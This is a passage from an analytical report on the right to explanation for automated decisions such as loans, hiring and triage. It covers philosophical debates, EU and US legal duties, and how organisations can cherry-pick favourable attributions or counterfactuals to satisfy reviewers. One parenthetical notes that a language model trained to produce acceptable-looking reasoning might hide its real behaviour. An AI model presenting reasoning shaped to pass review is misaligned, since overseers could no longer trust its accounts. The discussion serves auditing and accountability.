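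Huang and Grote note that Dishaw takes the opposing view, that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. They defend their own usage by arguing that reliability depends on a track record, which experts must assess over many cases, while an individual needs different information in a form that a lay person can use. But a defence of the whole model is the same for people it treated rightly and people it treated wrongly, so none of them can learn from it which group they are in.

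The dispute is partly about terminology, because Huang and Grote accept that a defensible model can produce a wrong decision, and discuss such cases under contestability. But the choice of term matters, because under their division the decision subject has to find the error in a single decision, whereas a bank that must justify each decision has to produce the grounds itself. Requiring the bank to do this is closer to accountability as Bovens defines it, where the actor owes the account.

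A model's overall performance isn't enough to justify its decision to the person affected. Suppose the bank tests two versions of its model on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows. The old version gets 80 cases wrong and the new one 50. An engineer has good reason to install the new version and then look for what the remaining 50 have in common. But a refused applicant cannot tell from these figures whether the refusal is a mistake. The improvement may even have harmed some people. If the old version was right about 20 of the 50, those applicants would have done better without the change.

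Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, make the general point that such evidence can justify or discredit a system but cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. Blame also depends on how the mistake came about. One of the 50 might be an applicant who would have repaid against the odds, even though the bank assessed them carefully on accurate facts. Another might be an applicant whose income a clerk mistyped. Both count as errors, but only the typing mistake is anyone's fault.

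Statistics can still give a reviewer a reason to ask questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, and that in certain areas of US law a decision-maker must offer an explanation when the pattern of decisions is lopsided.

### Errors that a counterfactual exposes

How much a counterfactual explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on what went wrong. It can work well against discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. Learning that a better test score would have got him interviews would help him contest the rejections, but he would also need to show that the illness had lowered his score and had little bearing on the work.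 In a simpler case, "you would have been offered an interview if you had been white" could be enough by itself.

The difficulty is getting hold of the right counterfactual, because many are true at once. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer would have hired Kenji with one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. Software that reports only the smallest change might mention the experience and leave out race. Sometimes no single change reveals the problem. An employer might reject a Black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but would have interviewed as a white man. In the terms used for the loan rule, race and sex together are then a necessary explanation, though neither is one alone. With ten yes-or-no characteristics to check, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations. (Huang and Grote propose letting people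 test a limited number of changes of their own choosing.)

They conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both recourse and contestability. Advice for recourse must concern something the person can change, such as experience, while the grounds the law forbids are mostly traits people cannot easily change, such as race or age.

Telling applicants what would have changed a decision can reveal errors in the data, but not reliably. Suppose Aisha earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 towards debts, a ratio of 30 per cent. The bank's limit is 40 per cent, but its outdated records list payments of $1,800, or 45 per cent. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a mortgage with a ratio below 40 per cent, she can work out that something is wrong. The same explanation would be useful advice to an applicant whose ratio really was 45 per cent. But the bank could instead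 tell Aisha that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would not reveal the error.

Huang and Grote recommend simply asking applicants to check their records. They think this guarantees that any input error will be found, but people overlook mistakes. If the bank used the wrong formula, Aisha would need to see the ratio it had calculated as well as her income and debts.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. A vegan diet can cause fatigue through lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't fit him. Someone would need enough medical knowledge to spot this problem from the counterfactual. The case is less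 clear than Huang and Grote suggest, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. The prediction may therefore be right for the wrong reason, as with the 50 loan refusals that involved a fault but were still justified.

### Advice for the next application

Recourse is also difficult because a counterfactual describes a different situation but not how to reach it, a point Huang and Grote take from Karimi and colleagues. A bank might tell an applicant to increase their income and savings, as if these were separate tasks, when a higher income would itself increase the savings. To give good advice, the bank must know how the features affect one another, which requires causal knowledge of the applicant's circumstances as well as of the model.

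Advice that gets a person accepted can also conflict with advice that improves the quality the model is meant to predict. Suppose that 90 per cent of past borrowers with a landline repaid their loans, compared with 70 per cent of those without, because people with landlines tend to have settled homes. The bank's model uses whether an applicant has a landline but not their debts, and the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80 per cent.

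The bank refuses an applicant who has no landline. If the applicant installs one, the model's estimate of the chance of repayment rises from 70 to 90 per cent and the bank approves the loan, but the true chance is still 70 per cent. Paying off another debt might raise the true chance to 85 per cent, but the model's estimate would not change and the bank would refuse again.

Recourse that helps the first applicants also matters to the engineer, because it makes the model worse at predicting what later ones will do. If 100 such applicants install landlines, the bank expects about 10 defaults and gets about 30. Once the engineer retrains the model on the new cases, the landline will count for less, and the advice will stop working.

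Vredenburgh mentions a similar problem with university rankings, where a university can climb the table by adding recreational facilities without making its students better off. She proposes telling people what generally causes the outcome the decision-maker wants, such as repayment, so that they work on the causes and not on the signs. Following that advice leads to acceptance only if the model responds to the improvement. The bank would have to base the model on causes of repayment, which it may not know well, and might have to give up some features that predict repayment without causing it.

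### What institutions owe

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions that they cannot realistically avoid. The argument rests on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and have mistakes corrected. People need causal explanations to plan, and they need the rule and the reasons for it to get a mistake corrected, because most people cannot see the significance of evidence alone. Behm learned from a friend that his test result was "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint, but few rejected applicants have a lawyer in the family.

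Personalised explanations of every decision would cost too much, so Vredenburgh asks institutions only to give a high-level account of the rules and to provide free experts who help people use it. But a high-level account can leave out whatever went wrong. Applicants to the faulty loan system could have known the published rule without discovering that missing files were producing false credit histories. The free experts are the best answer to this problem, since an adviser who sees many refusals may notice a pattern that no single applicant could, if the adviser has access to enough records.

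Leben (2023) argues in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* that explanations matter to decision subjects as evidence of whether a past decision was fair. Two kinds of counterfactual provide this evidence. The first shows that something under the person's control would have led to a better outcome, and the second shows that changing an irrelevant characteristic, such as race, would have made no difference. For example, "You would have got the loan with fewer missed payments in the last six months" is good evidence of fairness, even though the person can't go back and make the payments.

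Leben concludes that once a bank has shown that its refusal was fair, it does not also owe the applicant advice. Advice is a benefit, and if the bank owed it to everyone it had not wronged, the duty would have no limit. Vredenburgh would presumably reply that people need to be able to plan around institutions they cannot avoid, even when those institutions treat them fairly. A more serious objection is that a decision can pass both of Leben's tests and still be wrong. The bank's refusal of Aisha depended on her debts, which were under her control, and need not have depended on her race. It was unjustified because the bank's file was out of date.

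Some philosophers go further and argue that organisations should give people the reasons why a decision is correct, and that explaining how the system reached it then adds nothing of value. Models often rely on proxies. For example, a model might refuse someone a loan because of their postcode when their debts really are too high for it. Learning about the postcode would not show that the refusal was wrong, because only the debts determine that.

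This works best when the rules allow just one correct decision. Suppose instead that a policy permits the bank to refuse anyone with a recent default but doesn't require it to. Among applicants with a recent default, the system refuses Catholics and approves everyone else. Each Catholic applicant receives a true and permissible reason, and none of them can tell that religion made the difference. Defenders can reply that auditors should compare the decisions to check that the bank applies its stated reasons consistently. Such audits could well catch the bank, but by relying on them, defenders concede that the reasons given to each applicant were not enough.

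Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that such a right exists. It may be impossible to find out which factors made the difference to a very complex model's decision. People also often want to know why a factor counted. A lender might use a long loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely because it is associated with wealth, but Taylor finds it strange to ask a machine for its reasons. Finally, requiring explanations would expose organisations to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes instead, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

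This alternative has the problem that Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify, which is that outcomes across a population cannot show whether the bank treated one applicant properly. Huang and Grote also object that such proposals leave the individual with nothing to do. Taylor's other points have partial answers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think engineers can usually find the important factors by varying the inputs and watching the output, without understanding the model's internal workings, though this can be burdensome and they must plan for it in advance. The machine's lack of reasons also matters less if the bank, rather than the machine, must justify the decision. Taylor allows that a company may have reasons but observes that companies often keep them secret. That secrecy seems more like an argument for requiring disclosure than for giving up on it.

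Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes useful but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their argument is strongest against a right that covers every automated decision, and weaker against a duty limited to serious decisions by institutions that people cannot avoid, which is roughly what Vredenburgh defends. Huang and Grote, who want to preserve contestability, leave open how much of a burden it would be reasonable to impose.

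### What decision subjects want to know

These arguments rely on assumptions about what people want from an explanation, and there is little evidence about this. Leben suspects that people care more about whether a past decision was fair than about how to do better next time, but concedes that existing studies may not settle the question.

Some findings that Leben cites point in that direction. In an experiment on credit decisions by Lu and colleagues, people were less satisfied with an easily understood decision tree than with explanations that did not reveal how the model worked. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's judgements of fairness depend on whether a feature is relevant and whether the person chose it, although participants differed widely. In an older kind of experiment, people read about Anna, who picks one of two envelopes, gets the harder arithmetic problem and fails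 to win some chocolates. Asked how things could have gone better for her, most say she could have chosen the other envelope, and few mention that the organisers could have let her use a calculator. People seem to look for something the person could have controlled, but readers of a story about chocolates have much less at stake than someone who has been refused a loan.

The French admissions system provides evidence from people with a real stake in its decisions. Regional authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. In a 2023 poll, 83 per cent of respondents found the process stressful, and in a 2019 survey 27 per cent of students called the platform unfair. These figures show discontent, but not what information would reduce it. According to Tajouri and colleagues, rejected applicants usually want an explanation, a justification and a chance to persuade the person in charge of the course.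 Those who appeal may not be typical, since many come from educated families who believe strongly that merit should be rewarded.

One applicant for a master's degree in notarial law had a good academic record and had completed internships in the profession. After the university rejected her, she felt that it had ignored the internships and her plans to become a notary. To answer her, the university would have had to explain both what it considered and what it disregarded.

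## Legal duties to explain past decisions and to prevent future failures

The applicant who wanted to become a notary asked about one decision that the university had already made. Several laws now entitle people to an explanation of such decisions, whatever the philosophical case for a right to one. Other laws require companies to record, monitor and report what their AI systems do, so that future failures can be prevented.

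### Past decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but they can then demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

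In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid these duties by buying its scores from another company and making the final decision itself.

Courts disagreed about what "the logic involved" covers. As Górski describes, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights a system gives each factor, and an Austrian court took a similar view. The Court of Justice's legal adviser in the SCHUFA case thought people should also learn the reasons for their individual result.

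The Court settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because a lay person could not easily understand them. But telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

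That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which can leave an error hidden, as it could for Aisha. The Court said the explanation should enable people to contest the decision. A bank that told Aisha only that a larger deposit would have been enough would follow the Court's example without enabling her to do so.

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the decision subject may see. The authority or court may therefore receive details that the decision subject does not.

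Credit applicants have further rights under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also present their own case and ask the bank to review a refusal.

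The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers a wider range of decisions. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and access to essential services. If the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. Job applicants in Kyle Behm's position would be an obvious case.

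Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that credit applicants must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Duties aimed at future failures

Most of the AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems concern the system's future behavior. The Act places many of them on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. In the loan case, the bank is the deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the model itself.

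| Duty | Who receives the information | What they receive | Start date for uses such as credit and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Automatic records of events | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Deployer | Accuracy, limitations, known risks and help with reading outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people who oversee the system | The means to notice faults and avoid relying on the system too much | 2 December 2027 |
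| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Public authorities | A report, followed by an investigation | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider to monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer to monitor its operation. Answering a complaint is not among them. The logs could still form part of a decision record, but under Article 26 deployers need only keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Someone who complains after seven months may find that the deployer has deleted them. (Banks must keep the logs with the other documents that financial law requires, which may be for longer.)

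The instructions for deployers also affect what decision subjects can learn. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 86 requires the deployer to give the explanation, but the deployer may depend on the provider for much of its content. An employer that buys a system without that ability can describe its own procedure but may struggle to explain the system's score.

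Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. A nurse who checks a clinic's automated triage would benefit more from knowing which emergencies it often misses than from a full account of one past case.

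Incident reports come closest to serving both purposes. Their aims, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), include warning authorities early about harmful patterns and making providers accountable. Suppose the patient whose emergency the clinic missed was seriously harmed and the clinic's system counted as high-risk. Under Article 73, the provider would have to report the incident as soon as it established that the system had probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for some other incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

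A repair can destroy evidence, so Article 73 also requires the provider, during its investigation, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The authorities then have a chance to secure the old version. But the report goes to them, not to the patient, who would have to ask the clinic for an explanation under Article 86.

The start dates in the table need qualification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72, 73 and 86, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems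 becomes applicable* accordingly lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 72 and 73.

These three articles have little practical effect at the end of 2026 because they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The Omnibus also exempts systems already in use before the new dates until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers nearly the whole Act, including Articles 73 and 86. It therefore gives providers a reason not to redesign faulty systems, even though the rules are meant to prevent failures.

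The Commission also missed its deadline for guidance on serious incidents. The final version was due in August 2025 but was still unpublished when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in the summer of 2026. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale is due by 2 September 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must be specific. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

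The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear, but doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

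A lender that uses a scoring model must choose which factors to report when it rejects an applicant. The simplest kind of model is a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the factors. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

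| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 25 | 38 | 23 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 28 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 44 | 52 | 8 | 60 | 16 |
| Card balances | 41 | 44 | 3 | 50 | 9 |
| Income | 70 | 39 | −31 | 45 | −25 |
| Total | 180 | 203 | 23 | 213 | 33 |

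If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects credit history and time at the current address, while the second selects credit history and missed payments. The bank could therefore send a letter with either pair of reasons for the same refusal and would have used an accepted method.

Neither letter mentions the applicant's quickest way to get a loan. Suppose that paying off most of the card balances would raise the points for that factor from 41 to 65, bringing the total to 204, which is enough for approval. The applicant can improve credit history or time at the address only by waiting. Both letters omit card balances because the applicant's points for them are not far below average. A letter with four reasons would include card balances, but it would list them last under either method and would not indicate that reducing them would be enough.

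An engineer might need to fix a fault that the refusal letter does not mention. Suppose the scorecard gives too many points for high incomes, and this applicant should have received 50 points for income instead of 70. The refusal is still right, since the correct total is 160, but the bank is approving other well-paid people who are likely to default. Income cannot appear among the reasons in this letter because it raised the applicant's score. The people the bank wrongly approved receive no refusal letter, so an engineer who studied only refusal letters would probably never find the fault.

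The letter still helps someone who wants to contest the refusal. An applicant who has lived at the same address for 15 years would know from the first letter that something was wrong.

Choosing reasons is harder when the factors interact, because the model does not assign separate points to each one. Lenders can use feature attribution to divide up the score, but the result again depends on the comparison they choose. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, told lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a 2023 circular, the bureau told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that was not the real one. The circulars interpret the Act and Regulation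 B without adding to them, so lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew both circulars.

### Does credit law require a justification?

In August 2026, Górski argued that credit law should require "justifiable" AI and not merely explainable AI. The argument starts from evidence that technical explanations confuse the people who receive them. In one experiment, lawyers used to facts and arguments were unsure how to interpret passages in which software had marked the words that most influenced a classification. Górski doubts that credit applicants would understand a model's weights, or even its source code, any better.

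The legal argument relies on the Consumer Credit Directive, under which an explanation must cover the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic. Górski takes this to mean that a bank should give the kind of reasons people expect from a court's judgment. Just as a judge who consults an expert can't simply report that the expert decided the case, a bank that buys a credit score shouldn't simply report that the score determined its decision. Górski also cites European guidelines on automated decisions, under which organisations should explain why they consider the data they used pertinent.

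The directive's wording only partly supports this reading. A bank that says "You scored below our cut-off, so we refused" has explained how the score affected the decision but has not justified the cut-off. Other parts of Article 18 better support Górski's view. They require a credit assessment to use relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate, and they let the applicant ask for a review. A reviewer could not do this properly without asking the bank why it used this information and this cut-off. Read this way, Article 18 first gives the applicant an explanation, and the bank must justify its decision when the applicant challenges the refusal.

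A justification also cannot replace a causal explanation under the GDPR. The Court's phrase "actually applied" means that a well-argued letter about affordability would not comply if the score depended on something else. Górski would let banks keep a model's exact workings secret and concentrate on its place in the whole procedure. The Court does not require the formula either, but the company must explain how it used this person's data. Górski's broad reading is compatible with that because it includes both technical explanations and legal justification, although the paper's title suggests a choice between them.

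Regulation B fits Górski's argument least well, because it requires the lender to report the factors that lowered the score but not to defend them. Article 86 of the AI Act fits better, because the "main elements" of a decision could well include the rule the deployer applied. However, the text doesn't expressly require the deployer to show that the rule was acceptable.

In *Loomis*, an American case that Górski mentions, a justification took the place of an explanation. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a sentence even though the sentencing judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose owner kept its workings secret. The judge had given separate reasons that could support the sentence without the score, but the defendant could not learn from them whether the score was right or how much it had influenced the judge.

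### Reasons given at the time

American administrative law requires a federal agency to give its reasons when it makes a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange the shares on the same terms as other shareholders, relying on principles courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the refusal. The SEC then defended its order on other grounds, but the Court rejected this defence because the agency had not relied on those grounds when it made the order.

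The Court sent the case back. The SEC reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld the decision in 1947. The rule thus allows an agency to make the same decision again for better reasons, but a court cannot supply those reasons itself, because Congress gave the judgement to the agency.

This differs from the simpler test the complaints officer applied to the faulty loan system. Fifty of the system's refusals rested on a false credit history but were correct because the applicants also had a recent default and high debt. If a federal agency had made those decisions and recorded "default and short credit history" as its grounds, a court could not normally uphold them on the basis of the debt. The agency would have to reconsider the cases. It could refuse the same applicants again, but it would probably notice the false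 histories, so a rule about justification might also help an engineer find the fault.

*Chenery* allows some explanations that AI researchers would call post hoc. Suppose an agency refuses a benefit because of a model's score and calculates feature attributions only after the person sues. The attributions may be good evidence of what the model did, but the agency cannot use them to add a ground it did not give at the time. Calculating them on the day of the decision would not be enough either, because a list of contributions does not connect the facts with the law. An official has to adopt reasons and record them when making the decision.

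The rule does not guarantee that the recorded reasons are the real ones, because courts are generally reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking. The Supreme Court made a rare exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government said it wanted to ask about citizenship on the census to help enforce voting rights. The Court compared this reason with evidence of how the decision had come about and rejected it as contrived. For a model, the equivalent evidence would be a causal explanation and the decision record.

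Requiring reasons in advance may also improve the decision. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four functions of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting the people involved as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that giving reasons works mainly by making human decision-makers take more care when someone will examine those reasons. A model takes no more care when another program will explain its output. They conclude that explanations for the people affected mostly strengthen the decision-maker's authority, and could do those people more harm than good.

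That conclusion overlooks how a duty to explain can affect the choice of model. Before it refuses anyone, a lender that must give specific reasons has grounds to reject a model that cannot supply them. The explanations can also help people challenge decisions, as the letter would help the applicant who had lived at one address for 15 years. But *Chenery* binds federal agencies, not private lenders, so lenders face no such general bar on defending a refusal with new reasons.

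### One explanation or several

Together, these laws call for more than one kind of explanation. An engineer would get little use from a short letter that satisfies Regulation B, and would need logs too detailed to be the concise and intelligible account that the GDPR requires. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling even allows two versions of the explanation for one decision, with the confidential details going only to the authority or court.

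The explanations given to applicants and to engineers must still agree about what happened. The Court reads the GDPR as requiring a company to explain the principles it actually applied, and Regulation B requires a creditor to disclose the factors it actually scored. Neither law allows a company to give the applicant more convenient causes than those its engineers would find.

Under the AI Act, different organisations may write the explanations. In the clinic case, once the rules take full effect, the provider would report the missed emergency to the authorities and use the logs to look for the fault. The clinic would have to explain its decision to the patient only if the patient asked.

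## Explanations selected to satisfy a reviewer

Credit law forbids a bank from inventing reasons for a refusal, but it often lets the bank choose among true ones. Regulation B, for example, allows two ways of picking factors from a scorecard. A more complex model gives the bank a much wider choice. The bank can look at many explanations before it sends one, and a reviewer usually sees only that one.

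### One score, three rankings

Suppose a bank's model adds 24 risk points for a recent default. It adds 30 if the applicant has both high debt and a short credit history, but nothing for either alone. The bank refuses anyone who scores 35 or more. An applicant with all three problems scores 54.

The bank can measure how much each problem contributed in at least three reasonable ways. It can remove one problem at a time from this applicant and see how far the score falls. It can add one problem at a time to an applicant who has none and see how far the score rises. Or it can add the problems in every possible order and average the increases from each one. This average is called the Shapley value, and the popular attribution method SHAP is based on it. High debt adds 30 points in the half of the orders where it comes after the short credit history and nothing in the other half, so its average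 is 15.

| Method | Recent default | High debt | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem from this applicant | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Add one problem to an applicant with none | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order (Shapley value) | 24 | 15 | 15 |

All nine figures are correct, but the default ranks last under the first method and first under the other two. If a short credit history counts against recent immigrants, the bank has a motive to avoid the first method. A reviewer who saw only the Shapley values would have no reason to suspect that another method reverses the order.

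Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found similar disagreements with real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied four attribution methods to its prediction for one person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, whereas a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. The results of a single method also depend on its settings. SHAP compares a person with a reference group, and in a small artificial example, changing that group from the person's own population to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

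The choice of model also affects the explanation. On data about diabetes patients, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for patients on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, two models had similarly low error rates. For one of them, changing a single measurement could reverse a prediction in many ways, but for the other no single change could. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how someone could search through models that are each defensible until one gives the explanation they want. In general, people can make a model or its explanations look acceptable while its behaviour stays the same. (Training a language model to write acceptable-looking reasoning may carry a similar risk.)

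### Cherry-picking a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of them for each applicant in a German credit dataset with 20 features. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means to choose among them unfairly and tests whether an auditor could detect it.

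Their definition starts with all the counterfactual explanations that an organisation's models and methods produce for a case. The organisation ranks these by some criterion, such as changing the fewest features, and breaks ties by a fixed rule. It cherry-picks if it reports any explanation other than the one ranked first.

In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The software finds five counterfactuals, including these two:

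| What would have led to approval | Features changed | Distance from the real case |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank's criterion is the fewest changes, the first explanation ranks highest, and the bank is cherry-picking if it reports the second to avoid mentioning gender. But the bank can then claim that its criterion was distance, with income and age scaled from 0 to 1 and a change of gender or job type counted as 1. The distances are √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, so the second explanation ranks first. Both criteria are standard, and a reviewer can't tell from the letter that the bank switched. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance".

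The definition assumes that the criterion is sound and that the organisation fixed it before seeing the results. Without these assumptions, a bank whose real criterion was "never mention gender" would always report its top-ranked explanation and so would never count as cherry-picking.

The experiments used the same kind of census data and an imaginary organisation that avoided any counterfactual involving sex, marital status or family relationship. How much an auditor could detect depended on the auditor's access.

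With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the stated criterion and the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). The organisation ran DiCE, a counterfactual generator, with ten seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. When the organisation falsely claimed to report the closest candidate, the auditor could expose this by rerunning the procedure on ten people. When it claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people did not expose it, because other candidates had as few changes as the ones it was hiding. Among the first 100 people, eight reported explanations were worse than the best available. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would have about a 42 per cent chance of finding none of the eight.

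Even a perfect match would show only that the stated procedure can produce the reported explanations. The organisation might have tried other seeds or methods first and disclosed only the ones whose explanations suited it.

An auditor with partial access lacks something important, such as the seeds or the model itself. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seeds 50 times and the search's seeds 50 times, each with and without the ban on sensitive features, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the run with the ban gave better explanations, changing fewer features on average, even though the ban removes options. This can happen because DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so banning some features can steer it towards more useful ones. The ban brought no improvement in the other 75 pairs, so its effect was visible across the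 full set, but an auditor with a single run could not rely on that pattern.

People who have access only to the explanations, such as rejected applicants who pool their letters or a journalist who collects them, can detect almost nothing. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the model, method and criterion could be anything, no one can detect cherry-picking from the letters. An auditor has a better chance if the model is supposed to be simple. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, but its letters imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. A linear scorecard gives everyone the same points for income, so the bank must have misreported something.

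These experiments used one dataset, one type of model and mostly one search method, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. They also measure what an organisation could hide, not how many organisations do this. Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators in each field set a standard procedure in advance, including how to choose seeds, because auditors are unlikely to catch selective reporting afterwards.

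### When interests conflict

Bordt and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same freedom of choice. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a disputed loan. They argue that in adversarial settings, post hoc explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful:

1. An explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it is correct.
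2. For a complicated model there is no uniquely correct explanation, because every method relies on choices that someone could reasonably make differently.
3. A bank that expects a challenge will make the choices that suit it.
4. A reviewer who wants to check the explanation must be able to submit cases to the system. But a reviewer who can do that should test the decisions directly and ignore the explanation.

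In the invented loan model, the formula for the score is a complete and correct account, but there is no single correct way to reduce it to three numbers. This matters less for a short formula, which a reviewer can read directly, than for a neural network.

The fourth step works well for detecting discrimination, because a reviewer can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. It works less well for other problems. For example, submitting complete applications would never have revealed that the faulty loan system filled in short credit histories when files were missing. Testing also does not show which grounds the bank relied on for a particular refusal, and the bank has to state those grounds before anyone can hold it to them. Bordt and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how much a reviewer can establish by submitting cases.

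Later work has mostly supported them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could check explanations by pooling them. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model for all cases in some region around the applicant. To test the rule, an auditor needs other cases in the same region. If the region covers half the range of each of 20 unrelated features, it contains about one applicant in a million (1 in 2²⁰), so the auditor would need about a million cases to expect even one more. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations of typical modern models, and that only an auditor with much fuller access could. Their proofs do not cover SHAP and assume the auditor cannot choose which cases to submit.

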